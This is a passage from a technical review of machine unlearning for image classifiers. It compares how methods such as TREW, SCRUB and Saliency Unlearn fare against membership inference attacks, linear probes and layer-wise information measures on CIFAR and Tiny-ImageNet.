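CMIA measures how strongly the model associates forgotten images with the most similar retained class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis calls it MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbor". To test whether a network once learned automobiles, the examiner takes four steps:

1. Train several networks without cars. The main experiments use three.
2. For each retained class, train a small classifier to recognise that class from a single number. For truck, the number is the truck logit, and the examples are test images of trucks and of the other retained classes. The classifier in effect learns a cut-off above which an image counts as a truck.
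3. Apply each cut-off to test images of cars and count how many pass. The retained class with the highest average rate over the three networks is the nearest neighbour. For automobile it is truck, and 90.1 percent of cars pass.
4. Fit a new truck cut-off to the network under examination, using its own logits, and count how many cars pass.

Suppose real trucks have truck logits around 12 in both networks and images from the other retained classes have truck logits around 0, so the cut-off is near 6. A car with a truck logit of 9 in the retrained network and 4 in the altered network passes the cut-off in the first and fails it in the second, even if truck is its highest logit in both and both therefore label it "truck". CMIA can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same labels.

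As in the tests of TREW's tilt, the target score is the retrained model's, not 100 percent. A network that treated every car as a typical truck would score 100, and the gap from the retrained model's score would reveal that it had once learned cars. Matching the retrained score matters even more for classes that resemble their neighbours less. When the forgotten class is the digit eight in MNIST, its nearest neighbour is three, and retrained networks score 74.6 percent. For beavers in CIFAR-100, the nearest neighbour is shrew, and the score is 74.9 percent.

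### What CMIA finds

The scores below are percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Averages are over the ten choices of forgotten class, and ± shows the standard deviation. In the last column, the examiner uses only public data.

| Model | Automobile | Average over ten classes | Automobile, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrained | 90.1 | 95.3 ± 10.9 | 83.1 |
| TREW | 83.6 | 95.8 ± 13.7 | 86.1 |
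| fine-tuning on retained images | 76.7 | 84.8 ± 11.6 | 66.8 |
| method of Kodge and colleagues | 52.2 | 67.2 ± 17.8 | 47.9 |
| random labels | 35.2 | 49.2 ± 14.0 | 26.1 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 | 10.2 ± 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Saliency Unlearn | 6.5 | 9.6 ± 4.8 | 2.1 |

An examiner could easily tell that a model had once learned cars if it was unlearned with Saliency Unlearn or SCRUB. Saliency Unlearn trains the model on random labels for cars, so few of them get outputs like those of a typical truck. SCRUB pushes the outputs for cars away from the original model's outputs, but its objective doesn't direct them toward truck. Plain fine-tuning hides the earlier training much better because it lets the network classify cars by what it knows about the other classes. But it reduced average accuracy on the retained classes from 94.7 to 85.6 percent, while TREW kept it at 94.3 percent.

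On automobile, TREW comes closest to the retrained model, but the examiner could probably still tell the two apart. The three retrained networks have a standard deviation of 1.04 points, and TREW falls 6.5 points below their average. Three networks give only a rough idea of the normal variation, but a gap of about six standard deviations is unlikely to be chance. The gap is smaller for the digit eight (3.4 points) and for beavers (3.5 points).

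The ten-class averages make TREW look better than the individual results justify, because scores that are too high and too low offset each other. TREW's average is 0.5 points above the retrained average, but its score on automobile is 6.5 points too low. If both figures come from the same runs, TREW must score about 1.3 points too high, on average, for the other nine classes. The paper doesn't give the average absolute gap, which would show how far off TREW is for a typical class. Its overall comparison has a similar problem. It averages the signed differences on four measures, including CMIA, to get a gap of 0.59 points for TREW. Counting the overshoot as an error would raise that gap to 0.86.

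The standard deviations are large because the classes differ. No score can exceed 100, so an average of 95.3 with a standard deviation of 10.9 means most results are close to 100 and at least one is below 75. Some class probably has no single obvious neighbour, so even retrained networks divide its images among several other classes. The examiner therefore learns less about such a class from an attack that uses only one neighbour.

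The version with public data needs much less inside knowledge. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into two parts and trained the original model on one. The examiner trained a single network on the other part, leaving out cars, and set the cut-offs using test images and output probabilities. Most of the older methods still stood out clearly. TREW scored 86.1, this time above the target of 83.1. With only one retrained network, the examiner cannot tell whether a difference of three points is unusual.

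CMIA has other weaknesses as a measure of success. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who call it "heuristic", devised both the test and the method that does best on it, and both focus on similarity to a neighbouring class. CMIA also leaves out most of the output. If a retrained network and an altered network both classified 90 percent of cars as trucks, but the first classified the rest as ships and the second as cats, they could get the same score. An attacker trained on all the outputs, like those Baumhauer and colleagues used in 2020, could detect the difference.

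### Judging each photograph separately

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that many tests of unlearning are too weak because they apply the same rule to every image. A photograph that is hard to classify may get low confidence from any model, even one trained on it. A test with a single confidence cut-off would then misclassify it as an image the model has never seen.

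The U-LiRA attack makes a separate rule for each photograph. The attacker trains two groups of "shadow" models to imitate the model under attack. One group trains on the photograph and then unlearns it, and the other never trains on it. The attacker records the probability p that each model gives to the correct class and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's values to find which are typical of unlearned models and which are typical of models never trained on the photograph.

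Suppose that, for one photograph, the unlearned models average −4 and the others average −6, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack gives −4.5, the first curve is about 2.7 times as high as the second at that point, so the attacker would put the probability of past training at 73 percent.

To test whether an attacker can detect unlearned images, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. Against the unlearning method SCRUB, an ordinary attack was right less than 55 percent of the time. U-LiRA, a stronger attack, beat guessing by two to three times as much. These experiments removed only some of the images in a class, so the networks could still recognise the class afterwards.

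For whole classes, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three shadow models of each kind on CIFAR-10. The attacker had to say whether a given prediction came from an unlearned or a retrained model, and was right this often:

| Method | U-LiRA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| indistinguishable from retraining | 50.0 |
| TREW, two-layer variant | 67.7 |
| TREW | 71.1 |
| SCRUB | 71.9 |
| fine-tuning on retained images | 72.6 |
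| method of Kodge and colleagues | 79.3 |
| random labels | 96.8 |
| Saliency Unlearn | 97.5 |

TREW's outputs can still be distinguished from those of a retrained model, and TREW does only slightly better than SCRUB. According to the paper's abstract, its approach narrows the gap with retrained models on U-LiRA by 19 percent compared with the best earlier method. That figure fits the two-layer variant, which reduces the excess over 50 percent from 21.9 points to 17.7. For TREW itself, the reduction is about 4 percent.

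SCRUB does almost as well as TREW on U-LiRA but very badly on CMIA, probably because the two attacks use different parts of the output. In its original form, U-LiRA uses only the probability of the correct class, which is tiny for forgotten images under both methods. An attacker can use CMIA against SCRUB, so SCRUB's result on U-LiRA is weak evidence of its safety.

The examiner can also do better in the game than the accuracy of 71 percent per prediction suggests, because the examiner can send the model many photographs. If the errors on different photographs were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right about 99 percent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one network produces all the predictions and their errors are correlated.

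Three shadow models of each kind are very few for estimating two bell curves. Hayes and colleagues used 128 of each for every photograph, and Kodge and colleagues used eight for class removal. Better estimates would probably make the attack stronger, so the figures above are probably too favourable to all the methods. The differences of about one point between TREW, SCRUB and fine-tuning are too small to rank them, especially as the paper doesn't report the variation between runs.

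A mathematical guarantee would cover every attacker, including those nobody has tried. The usual guarantee is that any result's probability under unlearning is at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small allowance δ, and vice versa. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that this limits any attacker's accuracy to at most ½e^ε + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the limit is about 55 percent. TREW has no such guarantee, and an attack accuracy of 71 percent is inconsistent with one that strong.

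Lowering the forgotten class's probability too far can also leave a trace. In experiments with language models, Hayes and colleagues found that examples became harder to identify early in unlearning, then easier again as the model's errors on them grew abnormally large. The logit mask from the first section carries this risk even more, because no normally trained network would produce a logit of −10,000. An operator can avoid this by deleting the output.

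Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people who did not ask to have their data removed. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Hayes and colleagues found that one method made nearly 70 percent of the retained images easier to identify as training data. They suggest that the extra training on retained images leads the network to memorise them. TREW also trains on retained images, but its published tests measure privacy only for the forgotten class.

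### Tests by other groups

Lee and colleagues also ran U-LiRA in 2026, following the set-up of Kodge and colleagues. The attack was right 75.5 percent of the time against fine-tuning, 75.1 percent against the method of Kodge and colleagues and 81.6 percent against Saliency Unlearn. The first two figures are within about four points of those from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, but the figure for Saliency Unlearn is 16 points lower. These methods leak in both studies, but the exact scores depend on the set-up.

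In the same test, Lee and colleagues' own method had the best result, 59.6 percent. It resets some of the network's weights to random values, then trains the network again on the retained images. This brought the outputs closer to those of retraining, but test accuracy was 81.5 percent, compared with 86.7 for Saliency Unlearn. Lee and colleagues did not test TREW.

*SoK* (2026) examined three other approaches, including fine-tuning, in an unusual setting where some training images carried small changes meant to stop networks from learning from them. None consistently reduced the success of membership inference to its level on a retrained model, even when the target was a whole class. Judging by accuracy, some models appeared to have forgotten the images, but they leaked as much information about them as before, or more.

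All these attacks send ordinary photographs to the model, but an examiner can also use adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to mislead a particular network. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) proves that adversarial examples made against an unlearned model and a retrained one can be easier to tell apart than the two models' ordinary outputs, even when the unlearning method comes with a formal guarantee. TREW's training targets cover only unaltered photographs of the forgotten class, so there is no particular reason to expect its outputs on altered ones to match a retrained model's.

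All the published CMIA results come from images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The Tiny-ImageNet results for TREW include only accuracy and the standard membership test, and no CMIA experiment removes a person from a face-recognition system. Larger tests would take a lot of computation because CMIA needs at least one retrained model. Kodge and colleagues removed classes from networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but could not retrain those networks for comparison because it would have taken too much computation.

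### Comparing the model before and after

In the game, the examiner gets only one model, but a regular user of an online service may have saved its earlier answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that comparing old and new answers can reveal that an image was deleted, even if the operator retrains from scratch and the new model holds no trace of it.

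In one study, researchers deleted one training example at a time and retrained the model. Their attacker trained shadow models in the same way to learn how a deletion typically changes the output probabilities. They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a deleted example above one that was never in the training data, so 0.5 is guessing. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.548 for an ordinary attack on the original model alone. For a small network on MNIST, it was 0.511. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the comparison to sort examples into three groups: deleted, retained and never used.

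Deleting several examples at once made each of them harder to find. In one test, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when 0.2 percent of the data was deleted at once. Publishing only the label was an even better defence, because losing one example rarely changes a label. In another test, it reduced the AUC from 0.969 to 0.546.

Neither defence hides the removal of a whole class. If a service labels a photograph "automobile" in May and "truck" in June, and does the same for other cars, a user can see what happened without shadow models. In a face-recognition system with one class per person, such a change reveals that the system was once trained to recognise that person and that their class has since been removed. It does not show whether any particular photograph was in the training data, since new photographs from the class change labels too. Retraining without the class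 changes labels in the same way, so a better imitation of retraining would not hide the removal.

If the service publishes probabilities, someone who saved its answers from before the removal can also tell how the operator removed the class. If the ratios between the retained classes' probabilities are exactly the same as before on every saved photograph, the operator almost certainly deleted an output and rescaled the rest, because retraining would have changed those ratios.

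## What do the hidden layers still hold after the outputs have changed?

An output filter or an edit to the last layer leaves the features in the hidden layers unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the model and some labelled photographs can train a new last layer on those features and recover essentially the original classifier. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledged the "shallowness" of their filter and hoped later methods would reach deeper into the network.

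Methods that train the whole network may also change the features. Testing the outputs cannot show whether these methods remove the class, so one has to examine the features directly.

### Equal outputs do not imply equal features

The earlier example of an original model packaged with a retrained one showed that a model's file can still hold what its outputs no longer show. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that this can also happen within a single network.

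Their proof relies on directions that the last layer ignores. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and after one CIFAR-10 class is gone, its last layer has nine weight vectors. At least 503 independent directions are at right angles to all nine. Let z be a step in one of these directions, so that Wz = 0. Now take a retrained model with features h(x), and imagine a second model that has the same last layer and the same features, except that it adds z to the features of every forgotten image. For those images, the logits are

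W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x).

The two models give identical outputs on all the training images, but their features differ.

Suppose a network has two features, but its last layer uses only the first. The truck logit equals that feature, and the ship logit is its negative. A car with features (2, 5) and a truck with features (2, 0) then both get a truck logit of 2 and a ship logit of −2, but a new classifier that uses the second feature can tell them apart without error. In the general construction, if z is long compared with the normal spread of the features in its direction, a single cut-off along that direction separates all the forgotten images from the rest.

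Yong and colleagues call the theorem "modest" because it proves only that such a model can exist, not that any removal method produces one. Different features also don't always mean hidden knowledge. Rotating all the features, and the last layer's weights to match, changes the feature values without adding any information about cars. A useful test therefore has to check for information about the class itself, as a linear probe does.

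### What linear probes find

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied seven removal methods and probed the resulting networks. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the deeper ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. They removed either one class or a group of 3, 10 or 20, depending on the dataset, and averaged the results over five to ten choices of which classes to remove.

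The linear probe freezes the features and trains a new last layer on the complete training data, including the forgotten class with its true label. A simpler test, which involves no training, averages the features of each class and gives each test image the label of the nearest average. A high score means that images of the forgotten class still lie close together and apart from the others.

Two of the methods are new here. NegGrad+ trains the network to do worse on forgotten images and well on retained ones. UNSIR damages the network with noise designed to produce a high loss for the forgotten class, then repairs it with retained images. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent, averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

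| Method | Network's own output | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Saliency Unlearn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| fine-tuning on retained images | 47.7 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| method of Kodge and colleagues | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

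Random labels and Saliency Unlearn removed the class completely from the outputs but lowered the probe's score by only about 1.5 points. The other methods' effects on the score vary widely. A network retrained without the class scores 77.4 percent on the same probe, so a score near 70 is not evidence that removal failed. This probe detects no more of the class in the networks produced by the last three methods in the table than in the retrained network.

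On the harder datasets, no method lowered the probe's accuracy on a single removed class by more than eight points. With random labels on CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 79.0 percent and the nearest-mean score from 75.0 to 87.2. These averages cover only five classes, but an increase is plausible because random labels push the network toward nearly uniform outputs for forgotten images. The network can produce such outputs only if its features distinguish these images from the rest.

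Gao and colleagues also followed one network during training on random labels, with airplane as the forgotten class. Output accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the results of both feature tests hardly changed throughout. The class was just as easy to recover on CIFAR-100, where the learning rate was 30 times as high, so the gentle training used here (three passes at a learning rate of 0.0001) probably doesn't explain the result.

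Yong and colleagues probed a partly different set of methods on CIFAR-10. The retrained and altered networks that appear in both studies scored lower here, perhaps partly because Yong and colleagues trained the probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate. These scores are therefore comparable only with each other. The original model scored 98.2 percent and a retrained one 45.1. SCRUB was again close to retraining, at 46.0. Amnesiac and SSD, which had both reduced output accuracy to zero, scored 74.7 and 70.2. POUR-P, which alters the features just before the last layer, scored 83.4.

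UNSIR had a probe score of 54.2 in this study, but its network was only 27.6 percent accurate on the retained classes. A low probe score can therefore come from general damage to the network, so it is evidence for a method only if the network still classifies the retained classes accurately.

### Training only the last layer

If removal methods mostly act on the last layer, they should work about as well when nothing else can change. Gao and colleagues tested this by running the same methods with every earlier layer frozen. Each cell gives accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten class, for one CIFAR-10 class:

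| Method | Whole network trained | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on retained images | 94.3, 47.7 | 93.2, 0.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.9, 0.0 | 93.1, 0.0 |
| random labels | 92.9, 0.0 | 93.4, 0.0 |
| Saliency Unlearn | 93.2, 0.0 | 93.4, 0.0 |
| method of Kodge and colleagues | 92.0, 0.0 | 93.5, 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 91.4, 0.0 | 93.1, 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 91.8, 0.5 | 94.5, 0.0 |

When training only the last layer, every method removed the class from the outputs, and six of the seven kept more accuracy on the retained classes than when they trained the whole network. The last-layer versions matched the full versions less closely on CIFAR-100. When Gao and colleagues removed ten classes from that dataset, last-layer NegGrad+ had 66.9 percent accuracy on the retained classes, against 70.8 percent for the full version, and last-layer Saliency Unlearn still classified 4.2 percent of the forgotten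 images correctly.

Training only the last layer can also do well on stricter tests than accuracy. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately shallow method called head distillation, which freezes all the features and trains the last layer to reproduce the original model's probabilities with the forgotten class masked. These targets are the rescaled probabilities, so head distillation in effect builds rescaling into the weights.

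Reweighting took 6.2 seconds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The five methods it was compared with, which included fine-tuning, random labels and Saliency Unlearn, took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. Reweighting came closer to the retrained model than any of them on a membership inference test, and ranked second on the average difference between output probabilities.

Rescaling came closest of the six methods on average, but its membership score was still 8.6 points from the retrained model's. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) list more methods in a longer version of the paper, where fine-tuning the last ten layers came within one point. The result is consistent with the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found between rescaled and retrained probabilities, since a method can beat five others on average and still divide the probability wrongly among the retained classes. It shows that a method can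 outrank others on these output tests while leaving all the features unchanged.

Recovering the class from such a network takes little data. Jeon and colleagues replaced the last layer of several altered networks with a random one and trained the new layer on 1,000 images (2 percent of CIFAR-10), of which about 100 would show the forgotten class. Networks altered by random labels or Saliency Unlearn then recognised more than 82 percent of that class's test images, while a retrained network recognised at most 41 percent. Head distillation leaves the original model's features unchanged, so a head-distilled network would give the same result as the original model.

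### How the last layer turns away from the class

Gao and colleagues explain these results with neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers late in training, when they make almost no mistakes on the training images. The features of each class bunch tightly around their average, the class mean. The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, forming a simplex. Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the direction from this centre to the class mean, so the network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

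With three classes, the simplex lies in a plane, as three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- automobile mean: (0, 1)
- truck mean: (−0.87, −0.5)
- ship mean: (0.87, −0.5)

If the weight vectors equal these means, a car's features, which lie at the automobile mean, give a logit of 1 for automobile and −0.5 for each other class.

When a removal method uses random labels, training on a car labelled "truck" moves the automobile weight vector away from the car's features and the truck vector toward them. NegGrad+ and TREW's tilted target also push the automobile vector away from the car's features. If those features don't change, the automobile vector shrinks to zero and then points the opposite way.

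Proposition 1 in the paper describes where this ends for NegGrad+, assuming perfect collapse and class means that do not move. The forgotten class's weight vector is a negative multiple of its own mean. The weight vector of each retained class is a mixture of its own mean and a positive share of the forgotten one. In the plane, one possible outcome is

automobile weights = −0.8 × automobile mean = (0, −0.8)

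truck weights = 0.8 × truck mean + 0.2 × automobile mean = (−0.69, −0.2)

ship weights = 0.8 × ship mean + 0.2 × automobile mean = (0.69, −0.2).

The truck and ship vectors have turned by only about 14 degrees, while the automobile vector has turned by 180. The logits change as follows:

| Photograph | Automobile | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, before | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| car, after | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
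| truck, before | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| truck, after | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The network now never labels a car "automobile", but the car's features are still at (0, 1), exactly on the automobile mean and 1.73 away from the other two class means. A nearest-mean test or a new last layer would still classify it as an automobile. Gao and colleagues measured the same misalignment in real networks. After removal, the forgotten class's weight vector had moved away from its class mean, while those of the retained classes had mostly stayed aligned with theirs. Their remedy builds on this finding by tying each weight vector to its class mean.

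The proposition provides less assurance about the retained classes. In the table, the reversed automobile vector raises a truck's automobile logit from −0.5 to 0.4, and doubling the vector's length would cause trucks to be labeled "automobile". The paper's corollary proves only that accuracy on the forgotten class is zero, and it compares the directions of the weight vectors, not their lengths.

Solving the stated objective for its minimum shows that this is a real problem. For a photograph of a truck, the truck logit minus the automobile logit is a positive multiple of

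(1 − P) − ε(1 − s),

where P is the truck probability on trucks, s is the automobile probability on cars, and ε is the weight of the forgetting term relative to the retaining term. The proof uses ε = 1, which leaves s − P. That is negative for any network that recognises trucks and has forgotten cars, so no such network can be at the minimum. With a weight of 0.1, the two goals are compatible as long as P stays below about 0.9. In the experiments, training stopped after three passes and kept the retained accuracy high, so the proposition is a better guide to the direction in which the weights move than to where they end up.

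Not every network comes close to neural collapse. In the network on which Wang and colleagues tested TREW, the reported weight vectors of automobile and its nearest classes pointed in nearly the same direction, far from the simplex arrangement. The geometry is therefore an idealisation, but it probably explains why the features change so little. Once the last layer's weight vectors have rotated, the outputs already match the training targets, so the loss produces only small gradients in the layers below.

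### Measuring class information layer by layer

A linear probe sees only the final features, and only what a linear classifier can extract from them. Jeon and colleagues therefore estimate how much any layer reveals about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. The quantity is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. Write Z for the activations at some layer and Y for a label that is 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others. Then

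I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y|Z) is what remains once the activations are known. If one image in ten belongs to the class, H(Y) is 0.325 in natural-logarithm units, so no layer can hold more than that.

To estimate the information at one layer, they freeze the network up to that point, reset the later layers to random values and train them again on a new task. The retrained part turns each image's activations into a vector v. Two further vectors, g₀ and g₁, stand for the labels 0 and 1. Training tries to make v match the vector of the image's own label better than the labels of the other images in the batch. The score is the batch average of

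ln [exp(v · g_own) / average of exp(v · g) over all the labels in the batch].

If the layer separates the class perfectly and a tenth of the batch belongs to it, the score approaches ln 10 for those images and ln(10/9) for the rest, so the average approaches its maximum of 0.325. If the layer holds no information about the class, the average score cannot exceed zero. Imperfect training makes the estimate too low, so it may miss some information.

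The information difference index, or IDI, compares these estimates with those for the original and retrained models, each added up over several layers:

IDI = (altered − retrained) / (original − retrained).

Suppose the estimates add up to 0.63 for the original model, 0.48 for the retrained model and 0.59 for an altered model. The IDI is (0.59 − 0.48)/(0.63 − 0.48), or about 0.73. A value of 1 means that the altered model holds as much class information as the original, 0 means it holds as much as the retrained model, and a negative value means it holds less than the retrained model. For ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues add up the estimates from only the last two blocks of layers, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in earlier layers.

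Head distillation has an IDI of exactly 1, and so does every other method that changes only the last layer or the outputs, since the activations are identical. The longer version of the paper gives these values for methods that go deeper:

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Unlearn | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| random labels | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
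| fine-tuning, whole network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| fine-tuning, last five layers | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| fine-tuning, last ten layers | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| retraining the last five layers | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| retraining the last ten layers | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Methods that change layers further from the output generally remove more information about the removed class. Retraining the last ten layers from random values on the retained images left less of this information than full retraining did on all three datasets, but it reduced test accuracy on ImageNet to 65.8 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for full retraining. The ranking of the other methods varies by dataset. SCRUB resembles full retraining on CIFAR-10 but leaves half the excess information on ImageNet, while whole-network fine-tuning shows the reverse pattern.

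A low IDI, like a low probe score, has to be checked against accuracy, because a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, scores −1.28 on CIFAR-10. The index also depends on the gap between the original and retrained models. In a related test, an attack that used the networks' activations picked out forgotten images 99.98 percent of the time in the original CIFAR-10 model and 94.89 percent in the retrained one. A model with an IDI of 0 can therefore still have features that reveal a great deal about the class.

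On CIFAR-10, the index and the probes give the same order for several methods: Saliency Unlearn and random labels leave the most class information, fine-tuning leaves less, and SCRUB leaves about as much as retraining. The order changes in the output tests, where fine-tuning came much closer to retrained models on CMIA than SCRUB did. The networks come from different studies with different settings, but the contrast is large. SCRUB's outputs show that a class was removed, though its features hardly do. Fine-tuning produces more convincing outputs, but its features still hold much of what the original model learned about the class.

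## How much would a model that never saw the class hold anyway?

If a linear probe recognises cars in an altered network, the network's features separate cars from the other classes, but the network may not have learned that separation from photographs of cars. The probe that Gao and colleagues used recognised 77.4 percent of a class's images even in CIFAR-10 networks retrained without that class, so a probe score means little without such a baseline.

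### How features can separate an unseen class

Suppose a network trains only on trucks, ships and cats, and learns one feature for wheels and one for height. It needs the wheel feature to tell trucks from ships and the height feature to tell ships from cats. On average, trucks have features (1, 1), ships (0, 1) and cats (0, 0). A photograph of a car, which has wheels but is low, gives (1, 0). Subtracting height from wheels gives 1 for the car, 0 for trucks and cats, and −1 for ships, so a cut-off at 0.5 picks out the cars even though the network never saw one in training.

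Gao and colleagues explain their result by noting that features learned for one task usually transfer to others, which is normally an advantage of deep networks.

But the network in the example never subtracts height from wheels. The probe learns to do that from 5,000 labelled photographs of cars, so its score reflects both the features and the labels. Cai and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two. On CIFAR-100, a probe recognised forgotten classes 75.50 percent of the time from the features of a retrained ResNet-18, but only 4.61 percent of the time from those of a network with random weights. The labels were the same in both cases, so most of the success depended on features the network had learned from other classes.

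Cai and colleagues also compared 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. The more accurate the model, the better a probe recognised the missing classes after retraining. In their main set of 21 classification settings, the probe averaged 78.4 percent on retrained models and 80.1 percent on the originals. That gap is misleadingly small because in 12 of the settings, retraining replaces only the last layer of a frozen, pretrained network, which leaves the features unchanged. The whole difference therefore comes from the other nine settings, where it averages about four points.

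One of the frozen networks is a face recogniser. In the test that removed one person, the probe scored 98.9 percent on both the original and the retrained version. Someone who asked for deletion therefore could not use this score as evidence that the operator had kept anything learned from their photographs.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* raises a related objection to probes, which is that a new classifier trained on enough labelled examples can separate the class from the others even if the altered network has kept little of it. The paper's own test passes random feature vectors, rather than photographs, through the last layer. Vectors that the last layer confidently assigns to a retained class keep that label, and the least confident ones get the label of the forgotten class. The test then retrains only the last layer on both groups. This can work because real images of a removed class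 also tend to get low confidence.

A network never trained on the class may also give low confidence to images of that class, so the test needs a control. *Source-Free Class Relearning* subtracts the score of a network retrained without the class. Only some of the removal methods that allowed substantial recovery scored higher than that retrained network. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also scores linear probes relative to a retrained baseline, in a setting where several organisations each hold part of the data.

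### Probe scores for retrained networks

The baseline varies a great deal with the dataset and with the number of classes removed. These are Gao and colleagues' figures, in percent, for networks that they trained from random weights. The last two columns give a retrained network's accuracy on the retained classes, first with its own last layer and then with the probe:

| Dataset, classes removed | Probe on removed classes, original | Probe on removed classes, retrained | Retained classes, own output | Retained classes, probe |
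|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 95.4 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 76.0 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 65.2 |

The most surprising result is that, in the single-class CIFAR-100 tests, the probe recognised the class more often in networks that had never seen it (85.2 percent) than in the original (75.0 percent). The tests covered only five classes with 100 test images each, and the original's scores varied widely between classes, so chance may account for part of the difference.

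Overfitting may account for some of the rest. The original network has fitted its training images of the class closely, so their features form a tight group that many test images fall outside. A retrained network has fitted none of these images, so its features for training and test images of the class are equally spread out, and the probe learns a region wide enough to include most of both. Such a region would also include some images of other classes, which is consistent with the 1.9-point fall in retained accuracy when the probe replaces the network's own last layer. That fall is about 190 test images, whereas the ten-point gain on the missing class is ten images. A probe's accuracy on the missing class is hard to interpret without its accuracy on the others, because a probe that assigned every image to the missing class would score 100% on that class.

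Removing several classes lowers the baseline. Each group of ten CIFAR-100 classes combines two of the dataset's 20 broader categories, so the retrained network's training data includes no classes closely related to the missing ones, and the network is not trained to distinguish the missing classes from one another. When only one class is missing, the other four classes in its category are still in the training data.

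The baseline also changes how to interpret the probe scores of altered networks. When Gao and colleagues tested seven methods on a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe did no better on any of the altered networks than on a retrained one. When they tested the methods on 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the probe did better on all seven altered networks than on a retrained one, by at least 24 points. The Tiny-ImageNet result is much better evidence that the networks kept something they had learned from the removed classes.

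A probe's score also depends on how many labelled examples it is trained on. With the full training data, the probe scored 15 points higher on CIFAR-10 networks altered with random labels than on retrained ones. In Jeon and colleagues' test with 1,000 images, the gap was more than 40 points. A probe with few examples has to rely more on structure already in the features, so it may separate the two kinds of network better.

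Pretraining can make the baseline almost useless. Gao and colleagues also tested vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Their "retrained" version started from the same pretrained weights and then trained on the retained CIFAR-10 classes. The probe recognised the missing class 97.7 percent of the time in the retrained version and 98.2 percent in the original. ImageNet contains many photographs of cars, trucks and animals, so the retrained transformers had already seen most of the supposedly missing content.

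### Why another study reports 45 percent

Yong and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network as Gao and colleagues, but after retraining, their probe recognised the missing class only 45.1 percent of the time, 32 percentage points lower than Gao and colleagues' probe.

Several differences between the protocols should have pushed Yong and colleagues' score up. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, while Yong and colleagues, by their definitions, measured it on the forgotten training images, which the probe had trained on. Their networks also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class but includes other vehicles. Their choice of class, airplanes, isn't a likely explanation either, because Gao and colleagues' scores for the ten classes have a standard deviation of only 4.6 points.

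A more likely cause is that Yong and colleagues trained their probe only briefly. Brief training was enough for the original network, where the features of each class form a compact group. The features of an unseen class are more scattered, and a probe probably needs longer to learn them. Gao and colleagues do not give their probe's settings, so one cannot check this directly.

The accuracy on the retained classes indirectly supports this. When the probe replaced the last layer, that accuracy fell by only 0.5 points in Yong and colleagues' retrained network, compared with 4.3 points in Gao and colleagues' networks. The first probe seldom labelled anything as the missing class, rightly or wrongly. The second used that label more often, so it recognised more of the class but made more mistakes on the other classes. Raising the first probe's bias for the missing class might have closed part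 of the gap, much as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean recovered the digit 3 by raising a single bias.

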